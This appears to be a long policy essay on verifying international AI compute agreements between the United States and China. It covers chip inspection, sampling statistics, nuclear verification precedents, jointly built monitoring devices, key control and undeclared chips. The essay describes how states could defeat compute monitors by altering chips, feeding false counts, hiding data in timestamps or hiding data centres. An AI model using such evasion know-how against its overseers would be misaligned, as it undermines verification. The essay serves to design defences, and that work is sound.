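Dissolving a chip to inspect it destroys the chip, so a laboratory can't use this method on the chips that go into the data centre. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to examine chips already in use. Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength slightly above 1,000 nanometres. Huang shines infrared light through the back of a chip on its circuit board and photographs the reflection from the metal near the transistors. He uses a consumer camera with its infrared filter removed, whereas an earlier research team used a tool that cost about a million dollars.

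The pictures show features down to roughly a micrometre, which is too coarse to show single logic gates in modern chips. But an inspector can count the large blocks, such as memories and data converters, and compare them with the published design. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* points out that even the smallest memory blocks are huge at this resolution. An extra memory added to store stolen data would therefore be visible.

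For smaller changes, Huang would combine the camera with a self-test whose correct answer depends on the state of many of the chip's circuits. A chip with hidden changes might need extra circuitry to fake the right answer, and a demanding enough test would make that circuitry large enough for the camera to see. By Huang's rough calculation, a 28 nm chip would need only a few bits of extra state in such a test. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works against a determined attacker.

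Ordinary X-ray machines reveal the outline of a chip and its wires but little of the circuitry, because silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays. A more powerful X-ray technique can map individual transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a light source the size of a building, and few exist. Sending chips to one of these sites would create a new opportunity to swap or alter them on the way.

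Infrared inspection suits a small governance device better than a whole accelerator. It requires a package that leaves the back of the chip exposed, and inspectors would have to remove any cooling equipment. It also conflicts with the secure enclosure, which keeps out the host's cameras as well as its tools. The host could photograph every device before the enclosure is sealed, but after that it would rely on checks that the seal is intact for evidence that nobody has altered the chip.

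### How many chips to destroy

Photographing every device under a microscope is impossible if the process destroys it, so inspectors have to work with a random sample. If *m* of *N* devices are altered and the inspectors examine *k* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered device is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The table applies this to the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, assuming that each has its own governance device.

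| Altered devices | 20 examined | 100 examined | 300 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.1%) | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 200 (1%) | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 2,000 (10%) | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of altered devices matters more than the size of the whole stock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing one device in a thousand. If someone has altered a thousand devices, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is 63%, whether the factory has produced a hundred thousand or a million. (The paper's footnote mislabels its formula as the chance that none does, but the 63% is correct.)

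These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered device it examines. If it recognised only 70%, the share of changes that Puschner and colleagues found at 28 nm, the chance that a sample of 100 would reveal at least one of 200 altered devices would fall from 63% to about 50%. Huang cautions that imaging can miss some alterations altogether, and a larger sample would not help detect those.

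The verifier and the host state need samples of very different sizes because they fear different things. A host state that wanted to hide half of its computing by falsifying the counts would have to alter about 10,000 of the 20,000 devices, and a sample of ten would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. A foreign manufacturer that wanted to steal model weights might need only one altered device in the right place, and a sample of 100 would have a 0.5% chance of including it.

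The host can make such a targeted attack harder by mixing the devices and assigning them to data centres at random. A manufacturer would then have to alter many devices to be reasonably sure that one reached the target, which would make detection more likely. If the factory altered the masks (the stencils it uses to print the circuits), every chip made with them would carry the alteration, and a single good inspection could reveal it. Even an undetected backdoor can't copy the weights from the accelerator's memory if the device has no access to that memory.

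Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s implies a price of about $30,000 each, so destroying a hundred would cost $3 million, or only 0.5% of the price of all 20,000. Laboratory time is the main constraint. At the speed of the 2023 study, photographing a hundred H100s would occupy one microscope for about 350 years, while a hundred small security chips would take just under seven. Ten microscopes could finish the small chips in eight months. The flexHEG paper also proposes saving time by testing the behaviour of all sampled devices but photographing only some of them.

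Behavioural tests can find faults that photographs miss, and the paper recommends feeding the sampled devices large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any provoke an undocumented response. But these tests can't cover every possibility. If a hidden function is triggered by one particular 128-bit number, a machine that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all.

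Sampling also can't show what happens to devices after the selection. Someone could replace an honest factory's devices in transit. Huang opened memory cards sold under the same brand and stated capacity and found very different chips inside, so the label on a package is poor evidence of its contents. The flexHEG paper proposes tamper-evident packaging, cameras and random inspections after installation. Who chooses the samples is just as important, because a factory that knew which devices the inspectors would take could make sure those were clean.

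### A small device or a built-in feature

A separate device made on an older manufacturing process makes nearly all of this work easier. It has fewer circuits for reviewers to understand, and its owners can publish them without revealing how the accelerator works. Its features are large enough to compare with the layout under a microscope, and destroying a sample costs little. Many factories can produce 28 nm chips, including some in China, so neither side would depend on the few companies that make the most advanced accelerators. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose logic the owner loads after manufacture. Their regular structure is easier to inspect, and a factory can't easily tamper with a particular function if it doesn't know where on the chip the owner will put that function.

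A feature inside the accelerator would get more reliable information, because it can read the chip's counters directly and an operator would need advanced equipment to interfere with signals that never leave the silicon. But it would share that silicon with the closed design that China distrusts. To rule out a hidden connection between the two, inspectors would have to examine at least the surrounding parts of the accelerator, which are made on a far more advanced process than the one where Puschner and colleagues began to miss changes.

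What the outside device can monitor depends on where it is installed. A device in the network card can monitor traffic through that card, but GPUs in the same rack can exchange data over faster links that bypass it. This may be tolerable if the limit is high. In a quarter, 72 chips that each peak at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second could perform at most 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is well below 10<sup>25</sup>. A device in the module that manages the server would be easier to install and could read the power supply, but it would be off the main data path, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

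Neither position lets the device observe the arithmetic inside the accelerator. The device could get operation counts from the accelerator, but it would then rely on a closed chip to count accurately. It could also read the accelerator's memory and repeat some calculations, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify what the device reads. Reading the memory would also expose the model weights to the device. A processor fast enough to keep up with even one of Blackwell's 192 computing units would no longer be small if made on an older process. Enabling the device to check more makes it harder to inspect and increases the damage a backdoor in it could do.

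A simple device that adds up counts and signs a threshold report would avoid most of these problems, but the accelerator itself would remain closed. On an Nvidia chip, China could rule out a hidden function in the device but not in the GPU. The device would be the only new part China had to inspect on a Huawei chip, but the American verifier would have to trust counts from a closed Chinese accelerator.

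## Joint audits and control of the keys

China would inspect a governance device to make sure it leaks nothing, while the United States would want evidence that nobody in China could falsify the device's reports. The two aims conflict because each government wants to be the last to check the device before it goes into service. Nuclear arms-control specialists have worked on this problem since the 1990s. In their terms, certification is the host's check for leaks, and authentication is the inspectors' check that the results are genuine.

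### Detectors that show only pass or fail

A state that dismantles a nuclear warhead may need to prove that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its readings would also reveal secrets about the weapon. An information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures, hides the readings from the inspectors and shows them only whether the object passed. A threshold report would similarly limit what inspectors learn about a data centre.

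The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. A container would pass if it held plutonium, the plutonium's mass was above an agreed minimum, and its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below an agreed limit. Inspectors would then seal and monitor the material, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. *Verification Is Possible* reports that negotiators had produced nine drafts of a model agreement when political changes in both countries ended the initiative.

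Scientists continued to work on the detector, known as AVNG. The United States paid for it, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built it and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur, *AVNG*, 2019). A 2001 paper had set out the requirements, so the project took about eight years.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, explains why it was hard to satisfy both sides. The host cares more about protecting its secrets than about proving its declaration. The inspectors care most about checking the declaration, but they can't see the data behind the result. They have another reason for doubt because the host usually supplies the equipment, which has to meet the safety and security rules of the host's nuclear sites.

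The Americans insisted on joint measurements of plutonium standards, which are samples of known composition. Luke considers this only a partial solution. A rigged detector could distinguish the samples from real warheads and give accurate readings only during tests. A compute meter could be rigged in the same way, to give accurate readings only when it detected the inspectors' test program.

The specialists met twice a year in the early stages and spoke by telephone every month, yet Luke thought they should have communicated more. Staff turnover caused further delays. Luke concluded that adversaries can design a measuring system together, but only for a narrowly defined task, and called general research into "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources. This favours a governance device that produces one agreed report over a general-purpose monitor whose tasks the two sides would settle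 later.

### What Britain and Norway built

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing an information barrier together. Their paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), describes a radiation detector connected to a small battery-powered computer. The device showed a green light if the container held the declared material and a red light if it held too little or none of it. The device then deleted its data.

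Each country built a prototype from the joint design, using ordinary commercial components in removable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and they could then take the original away to examine it. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, because it might still contain secrets. That is also the module a cheating host would most want to alter.

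The two countries tested the prototype detectors in June 2009 at a mock weapons site in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear power called Torland and Britain playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but the exercise provided little evidence about whether they could resist a dishonest host, because the host supplied all the equipment in the secure area and the exercise did not include checks that it was genuine.

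An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 was more frustrating. The British hosts refused to describe how the containers were built, so the Norwegian inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals or the detector would work. They also knew too little about the building to rule out interference with the measurement. A data centre operator could cause the same problem by letting inspectors examine a monitoring device but not the wiring around it.

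Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the device measured real plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The developers then improved its accuracy and tested it on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but needs a complex program to translate it for the machine, while assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the machine runs.

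After eight years the two countries still described the device as a research tool, even though they were allies with little reason to cheat each other. A device that compares a compute total with a limit would be easier to build in some respects. It would work with exact numbers instead of noisy radiation measurements, and its designers could test it on ordinary AI chips without handling anything as secret as a warhead. But an American-Chinese team would have to assume that each side was looking for ways to deceive the other.

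### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without trusting a computer. Their method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, such as one inspectors picked from a deployed missile. It uses detectors filled with a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles.

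1. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors. It fills each detector with some bubbles in advance, so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total.
2. The inspectors choose at random which set to place behind which warhead.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds more bubbles.
4. The inspectors count the bubbles. If both warheads are genuine, every detector shows about the same total.

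Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles per detector, and a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 3,800 in one of them. The host puts 1,200 bubbles in that detector beforehand. The inspectors then see about 5,000 in every detector, so they learn nothing about the design from the pattern.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare one set of detectors to match the fake. But the inspectors would have a 50% chance of putting that set behind the reference warhead, where the totals would be wrong. Five independent repetitions would raise the chance of catching the host to about 97%.

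The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Two years later, a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the principle on arrangements of metal cubes. If someone misaligned a warhead by accident, the bubbles would no longer add up to a flat pattern, and the inspectors might glimpse part of its design.

The method doesn't transfer directly to AI training, since there is no reference run that every permitted run should match. But the random choice in the second step is useful for governance devices. If the inspectors choose only after the host has finished its preparations, the host can't reserve untampered equipment for the tests.

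### Reading source code is not enough

Britain faced a problem with Chinese telephone equipment much like the one China now has with American chips. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, to examine its products for British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, but the staff held British security clearances and worked under the supervision of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The staff could read Huawei's source code, the version of a program that people write.

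Network equipment runs a translated version of its source code, called a binary. The binary depends on the exact tools and settings used for the translation, and sometimes on the date or folder names. If reviewers translate the source code themselves and get a different file from the one in the product, they can't easily tell whether the difference is harmless or conceals an extra function.

In 2018 the board overseeing the centre reported that the reviewers couldn't be confident that the Huawei code they had read was the code running in British networks. The board could offer only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the security risks. A year later, it said Huawei had made no material progress on the problems it had raised. In one base station's software, the reviewers found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

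British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese government had caused them. Even without a backdoor, years of access did not give Britain the assurance it wanted. An agreement on governance devices should require reproducible builds, in which both states independently compile the same source code and get identical files. Each state could then compare its file with the contents of the device.

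In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its main technical reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make future products much harder to assess. A governance device could also become harder to assess if sanctions cut off the supply of one of its parts.

China has experience as the reviewer. In February 2003 Microsoft agreed to let a Chinese government testing centre inspect the source code of Windows, and in 2016 the company opened a "transparency center" in Beijing for such reviews. Harack and colleagues cite Microsoft and Huawei as precedents for showing secrets to a government in a tightly controlled room.

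The reviews did not settle whether China could trust Windows. In 2014 China banned Windows 8 from new government computers. In 2017 Microsoft announced an edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, developed with a Chinese state-owned company. It let officials manage updates themselves and use Chinese encryption algorithms. China had wanted control over parts of the system as well as the right to read its code.

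### China's own security module

China had already made a similar choice about hardware. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and measures the software that starts the machine. Mainly American companies, including Intel, Microsoft and IBM, led the development of the standard. Early versions used the American hash function SHA-1 and RSA, an encryption and signature method invented in the United States.

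China developed an alternative to the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), and published a specification in 2007. A TCM does much the same job with Chinese algorithms, signing with SM2, hashing with SM3 and encrypting with SM4. For years, Chinese encryption rules kept TPMs out of many computers sold in China. Later versions of the TPM standard let manufacturers include the Chinese algorithms.

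A government may want national algorithms because it suspects that another government has hidden a weakness in a foreign standard. It may also want control over which devices count as genuine. A computer's proof of identity can depend on the root key of the foreign company that made its TPM. If that company withdrew its certificates, the TPM would still work, but others might stop accepting the statements it signs. With Chinese modules and a Chinese root key, the decision about which devices count as genuine is made in China.

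An attestation scheme for AI chips would raise the same questions. If chips had to sign every report with an American algorithm under an American root key, China could reasonably object even if the design was public and the chip leaked nothing. The United States would have equal reason to reject a scheme that relied entirely on the Chinese algorithm SM2 and a Chinese key.

### Monitors that both states build

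Harack and colleagues, in a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommend putting new monitoring functions in separate devices. Each device would have one narrow purpose, and the two states could make it together on an older manufacturing process. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install.

Several months seems very optimistic, given that Petrie and Aarne expect their device to take two to four years. Harack and colleagues themselves say the cost and timing of network monitors are uncertain. They also note that work on verification technology for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began years before it was signed. Governments that want a device to be ready for an agreement would have to start developing it before they reach the agreement.

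Their main example is a network monitor. It would record the data passing between groups of chips, give the host the full record and send the verifier only hashes of it. The hashes would commit the host to that record, and the host could reveal it in a protected place if the verifier later questioned a training run.

The amount of data is a serious obstacle. In the earlier example based on Llama 3.1, each pod of 128 chips sends about 131 gigabytes a second during training, or 11.3 million gigabytes a day. A run on 16,000 chips would produce about 1.4 billion gigabytes a day to store. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring only what enters and leaves a pod or a whole data centre. Monitoring each pod would still produce too much data when pods train together, so the monitor would have to be at the edge of the cluster, or the host would have to recreate most of the record by re-running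 the work.

If neither state trusts the other's monitor, each could supply one for the same cable. Both monitors would compute hashes of the traffic, but only the host's would keep a readable copy. A mismatch would mean at least one monitor was wrong, and a third from another country could help identify which. The host would still have to ensure that the verifier's monitor could not send out the traffic it handled.

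In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the hardware and the analysis for network monitors among the unsolved problems. Nobody had a reliable way to prove from a cluster's traffic that it had done only the declared work. A report on whether total compute had passed a threshold would need only the simpler device that reads operation counts.

### A data centre that neither side controls alone

To check a claim about a particular model, someone or something has to examine the training record. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre, preferably in a country that isn't closely aligned with the United States or China. Both countries would inspect the machines and guard the doors, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

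A check would resemble Shavit's proposal to inspect training transcripts in a trusted cluster. The main differences are that the hashes could come from network monitors instead of firmware on the chips, and that the host would send the encrypted record abroad.

The host could leave runs out of its records, so the verifier would need to know that the monitors cover every connection. The host could also hide data in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers that look like random noise. Harack and colleagues would guard against tests that leak secrets by letting each side review the other's code before it runs, though the verifier could keep some test questions hidden.

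Human experts could examine unclear cases in the same building. Their memories can't be erased as a computer's can, so each expert would send out only one bit per judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest that an expert could do this simply by raising a flag visible from far outside. In extreme cases, they imagine experts living in isolation for years after seeing a secret, though they consider this unworkable in most situations.

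It is also unclear how anyone would monitor the building. If no signals may leave it, the governments can't easily tell from outside whether someone has tampered with the machines, but any monitoring data allowed out could carry secrets. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no publicly known solution would reliably protect such a facility against the most capable states. They would let either side wipe or even destroy the computers if someone attacked the facility.

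Sending a leading company's training data and weights abroad would be a large concession for China. China would more easily accept a facility on its own territory, but the United States would then worry that China might seize the building or interfere with the tests. Threshold reports on total compute or cluster size need no such facility, which is a strong reason to begin with them.

### One device from design to repair

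A procedure for a simple device that measures total compute could use several of these lessons. Suppose a Chinese data centre has the 20,000 chips from the earlier example in 278 pods. Each pod gets two monitoring devices, one made in each country from the same design. Both read the same operation counts and must agree on the total.

1. Engineers from both states write the specification and source code together and justify each choice. Either side could slip in a weakness that only its own spies know how to exploit, and careful review is the main defence. Each state then builds the software independently, and the two files have to be identical.
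2. Each state makes 350 devices in its own factory. The United States could add a hidden transmitter to its devices, while China could make its own undercount.
3. Each state picks 40 of the other's devices at random. It examines some destructively and keeps the rest for later comparison. The maker could try to swap the remaining devices afterwards, so guards from both states watch the store. The tests also teach each side how to attack the devices, which would help China more because it will have the installed ones on its territory.
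4. Chinese technicians install 278 devices from each country while American inspectors watch. Each side adds its own seals. China could tamper with the wiring that supplies the counts, and an inspector could try to plant a sensor.
5. The installed devices generate their signing keys, and each state certifies the keys in the devices that it made. A report is valid only if both devices in a pod have signed the same figure. China could still try to extract a key from an American device.
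6. When a device fails, technicians replace it with one of the 32 spares from each country. China could fake a failure to get access to a device, and the United States could delay a replacement by refusing to certify its key. Both sides watch the destruction of the old device.

The keys don't exist until after the sampling, so nobody can copy a valid key from a device in a laboratory. The inspectors choose their samples after the factories have finished their work, as in the warhead method.

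The fourth step is the hardest to protect. In the 2009 exercise, the Norwegian hosts took the inspectors' telephones and watches, gave them pens and notebooks, and attached the seals themselves under supervision. Similar rules would protect a data centre from planted sensors. The inspectors would also need to examine the wiring between the chips and the devices. The British hosts' caution in 2010 suggests that agreeing on this may take long negotiations. Seals can be cheap. Harack and colleagues mention glitter glue, which dries in a random pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare on the next visit.

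*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rivals could also put one enclosure inside another, with each state building one, so that an intruder would have to defeat both. They also propose that each state make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They would not use this arrangement for the processor inside, because a deliberate flaw could let the maker restrict the other state's chips. They expect duplicate parts to be affordable, with overhead rising, for example, from 5% to 10%.

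### Who holds the keys

In the six-step procedure, neither government could forge a report by itself. China would need a key from an American device to produce a false report of compliance, and the United States would need one from a Chinese device to fabricate evidence of a violation. A false key certified by Huawei would therefore no longer be enough to forge a report. But if the accelerator supplied false counts, both devices would still sign them without detecting that they were false.

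Each state could use its own signature algorithm, SM2 for the Chinese devices and RSA for the American ones. China would have a practical reason to accept RSA on the American devices, because some forms of it, unlike SM2, leave no room for hidden data in the signature.

Some hardware accepts only a single root key, and then the two states would have to share it. They can split a private key *d* into two numbers, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, that add up to *d*, with each state keeping one. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer calculates

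*s* = *k* + *e* × *d*

Here *k* is a fresh random number and *e* is a hash of the message and some public values. Each state does the same calculation with its own random number and its own part of the key, and the two results add up to a valid signature. The whole key never has to exist on any computer, so a thief would have to steal both governments' parts. But both states would have to use the same algorithm, so separate signatures are a better choice where the hardware supports them.

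Whether the states split a key or use two, either state could block new certificates. They could give a third key to a neutral country and accept certificates signed with any two of the three. This would prevent a deadlock over repairs, but it would let the neutral country and one rival certify a false device without the other. For a device that only reports, a deadlock may be the lesser danger, because the chips would keep running and existing devices would keep signing reports until they broke.

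Keys can give a verifier more power when they protect the model itself. Harack and colleagues describe a system that encrypts everything leaving a data centre with one key from each state, so the host could not use a newly trained model elsewhere until the verifier finished its checks and released its key. They think this would usefully encourage the host to answer questions promptly. For China, it would come close to remote disablement, because Washington could withhold the result of a nine-week training run even though the chips worked normally. The verifier's keys should therefore only authenticate reports, and China should never need them to run a chip or open a model.

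## What limited reports can and cannot verify

The United States, as verifier, would have to decide how far it could safely restrain its own AI development on the basis of China's reports. If it held back its developers because the reports showed no violations, while China trained larger models on chips that never reported, the agreement would leave the United States worse off than having no agreement. China would face the same risk if it relied on reports from American chips.

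### Three packages and one forbidden model

The smallest package worth considering is a quarterly threshold report on the total compute of each declared site. A larger package adds an attested figure for cluster size. The most demanding one also includes monitors that the two states build together and a small trusted cluster inside the host state that re-runs random samples of the declared training.

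Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer with the 20,000 chips from the earlier example wants to train one with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. At their usual 40% of peak speed, the chips would need about seven months, so the run would span at least three quarters and every compute report would pass.

A verifier could calculate from a report on cluster size that the site could have performed up to 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three quarters. A violation would therefore be possible, but the developer might just as well have used the chips to run a chatbot. The size report would be more useful if the agreement also capped clusters at 3,170 chips, too few to reach the limit within a year. The developer could then try to split a training run among several small clusters.

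The developer would have to declare its training runs, and their operations would have to add up to roughly what the monitors had counted. If it declared the forbidden run as three shorter ones, the trusted cluster could re-run parts of them and discover that one started from another's final weights. The cluster could be quite small, since 100 chips at half their peak speed could re-run a thousandth of a run of 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about twelve days. The main weakness is that nobody has a proven way to recognise every false training record.

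| | Compute report | Compute report and cluster size | Both, with joint monitors and re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations it would reveal | A declared site exceeds the quarterly limit or stops reporting | Also a declared cluster above the agreed size | Also a forbidden run on declared chips, even over several quarters |
| Violations it would miss | A forbidden model trained over several quarters; falsified counts; undeclared chips | A run spread over small clusters; chips kept out of the count; undeclared chips | Very good false records; runs within the margin of error; undeclared chips |
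| What the host discloses | One yes-or-no answer per site and quarter | Also the site's capacity, or a yes-or-no answer about it | Also site addresses and wiring to inspectors, and training records to the trusted cluster |
| Remote control from abroad | None, if the chip only reports and both states sign updates | None, if nobody abroad can change the size limit | None over the chips, though either state could block new monitors |
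| Readiness | Signatures exist, but counters that resist tampering don't | Inspectors can count racks now; automatic counting needs research | Years of development, with tests for false records still unproven |

These entries depend on accurate counts from the chips. On Huawei accelerators, the two smaller packages would give an American verifier little protection against the Chinese state, because Huawei could certify false keys. Jointly built devices would solve that problem, but an accelerator could still send them false counts. Power readings and re-run samples would expose some of these false counts.

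A failed check also needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, stricter monitoring, a temporary pause of the chips and partial penalties. With only a compute report, the verifier could ask why a site had exceeded the limit but couldn't check the answer.

### Chips that never report

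All three packages depend on the host to declare its chips. If the host left out 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and ran them at 40% of peak in a secret hall, they would draw about 14 megawatts and could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days. The reports from every declared chip would still be accurate.

Outsiders would have trouble finding such a site, and public evidence is far from enough to rule one out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes what the research organisation Epoch AI could establish from sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch located the buildings that housed 15% and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. That leaves about 4.5 million without a known owner, or 450 times the hidden stock in the example. Most of these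 are probably in ordinary commercial use, and intelligence agencies may know where many are.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms, puts the search for covert projects in a separate group from checks on declared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following the chips from the factory instead of hoping to spot secret data centres, partly because few factories make them. The verifier could then proceed like an accountant:

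undeclared chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

If records showed that a country had made or imported a million chips, exported none and destroyed 25,000, it should have 975,000 left. If it declared 965,000, then 10,000 would be missing. The records would have to be very accurate to establish this, because a 1% error in the number made or imported would also be 10,000 chips.

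Aarne and Petrie think a census based on chipmakers' records could cover nearly all existing chips, since a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of them. They are less confident about secret government data centres, because a government can pressure companies to falsify their records. Accurate records would also have drawbacks for China. Washington could use the factory output figures to judge how well its export controls were working. A complete declaration would have to include smuggled Nvidia chips, which could expose the people who supplied them. China would probably want a promise that the United States wouldn't use the census against those suppliers.

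After the census, the verifier would have to watch for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if no chips can enter unmonitored channels, the verifier needs to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and their main equipment, and sending inspectors at random to check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips. Those inspectors might learn trade secrets about Chinese chip manufacturing, which American export controls target.

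Inspections of declared data centres can show that the declared chips are still there. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would need the right to visit places the host hadn't listed. Ansari notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections of this kind. A military base with no connection to AI would then have to admit foreign inspectors or arouse suspicion by refusing.

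Power data can help identify sites worth visiting, but a determined state could generate its own electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the largest naval reactors produce more. The paper also estimates that chips' computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the 14-megawatt hall's work would need only about 5.5 megawatts two years later. Sharing detailed grid data would also reveal a lot to a rival about the host's factories and bases.

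States might also put chips in unusual locations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could evade an agreement by putting them on the seabed. According to the paper, it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale of frontier training. The paper also assesses whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a site.

A secret data centre also depends on people who could reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes interviews with researchers, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems. It also suggests that national authorities pose as buyers or sellers to infiltrate smuggling networks. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour changes suddenly, and note that such agencies have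 identified undeclared nuclear facilities. No negotiated limit applies to what spies learn about the host. The verifier may also be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source.

Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres less sensitive than information about what the chips do, because a rival can't use the list to copy a model. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this could help the other side choose targets. China took no part in that exchange and has never opened its nuclear arsenal to inspection.

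### When the host owns the chips

Even a declared chip may report falsely, because the host physically possesses it for years and a capable state may be able to defeat its protections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that current AI chips probably aren't secure against states. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that hardware companies rarely invite the best outside laboratories to attack their products.

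According to Ansari, existing techniques could, in principle, stop a company that only wants to avoid reporting rules. A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive. The more serious danger is a state that can influence the design or manufacture of a whole production run, as China could with Huawei's chips.

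Ansari therefore recommends tamper evidence as the standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to ensure that misuse of nuclear material leaves traces, not to make it impossible. Seals and cameras could do the same for chips. Suppose a site hid a fifth of its work by altering 4,000 of its 20,000 chips to report no work. Even if the seals revealed only half the alterations, inspectors who examined 20 chips at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

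Aarne and Petrie would also have devices record when they are on or off, so that the operator has to explain any long gap. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could use them elsewhere.

Tamper evidence doesn't help against a flaw that lets an operator falsify reports without opening the hardware. Someone also has to inspect the seals, so a host that accepts signed reports because it wants no foreigners in its data centres would still have to accept some visits, or at least cameras that show only the hardware.

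### What the published estimates say about readiness

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, released *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024. It rates the feasibility of each mechanism and estimates how long it would take to design and put in place. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness.

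| Mechanism | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Inspections of chip factories | High, under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Bandwidth limits in network equipment | High, 1–2 years | Near-term |
| Secure enclaves on AI chips | Medium, 1–4 years | Requires R&D |
| Re-running samples of training | Medium, 1–5 years | Requires R&D |
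| FlexHEG devices | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D |
| Chips that work together only in a fixed set | Medium, 3–5 years | Speculative |

The two assessments rank the mechanisms in much the same order, but the MIRI researchers' time estimates are best cases. The researchers assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve the missing innovation in a year. Ansari's ratings come from one researcher's reading of the literature.

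The compute counter, which even the smallest package needs, is among the less mature mechanisms Ansari describes. H100s already have performance counters, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter against a hostile operator. Nobody had built and attacked a physical version of either of the two main purpose-built designs. Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, allowing up to four years for development and another four for new chips to replace old ones. A device that technicians attach to existing chips could be available sooner. The MIRI researchers think one version of flexHEG could be ready in under two years, not counting mass production and installation.

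A few companies outside China make nearly all the most advanced chips, so their governments can require new features in them. Ansari projects that this advantage will erode between about 2032 and 2036. This matters less for an agreement that China joins willingly, because Huawei could then add the features itself, though every new factory would make the chips harder to count.

Governments that can't wait for verification technology to mature could use human inspectors instead. The MIRI researchers argue that physical access can often replace immature technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and confirm how the cables run without any new feature on the chips. China would have less reason to worry about hidden functions, but it would have to let more foreigners into its data centres.

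### Six layers that cover for one another

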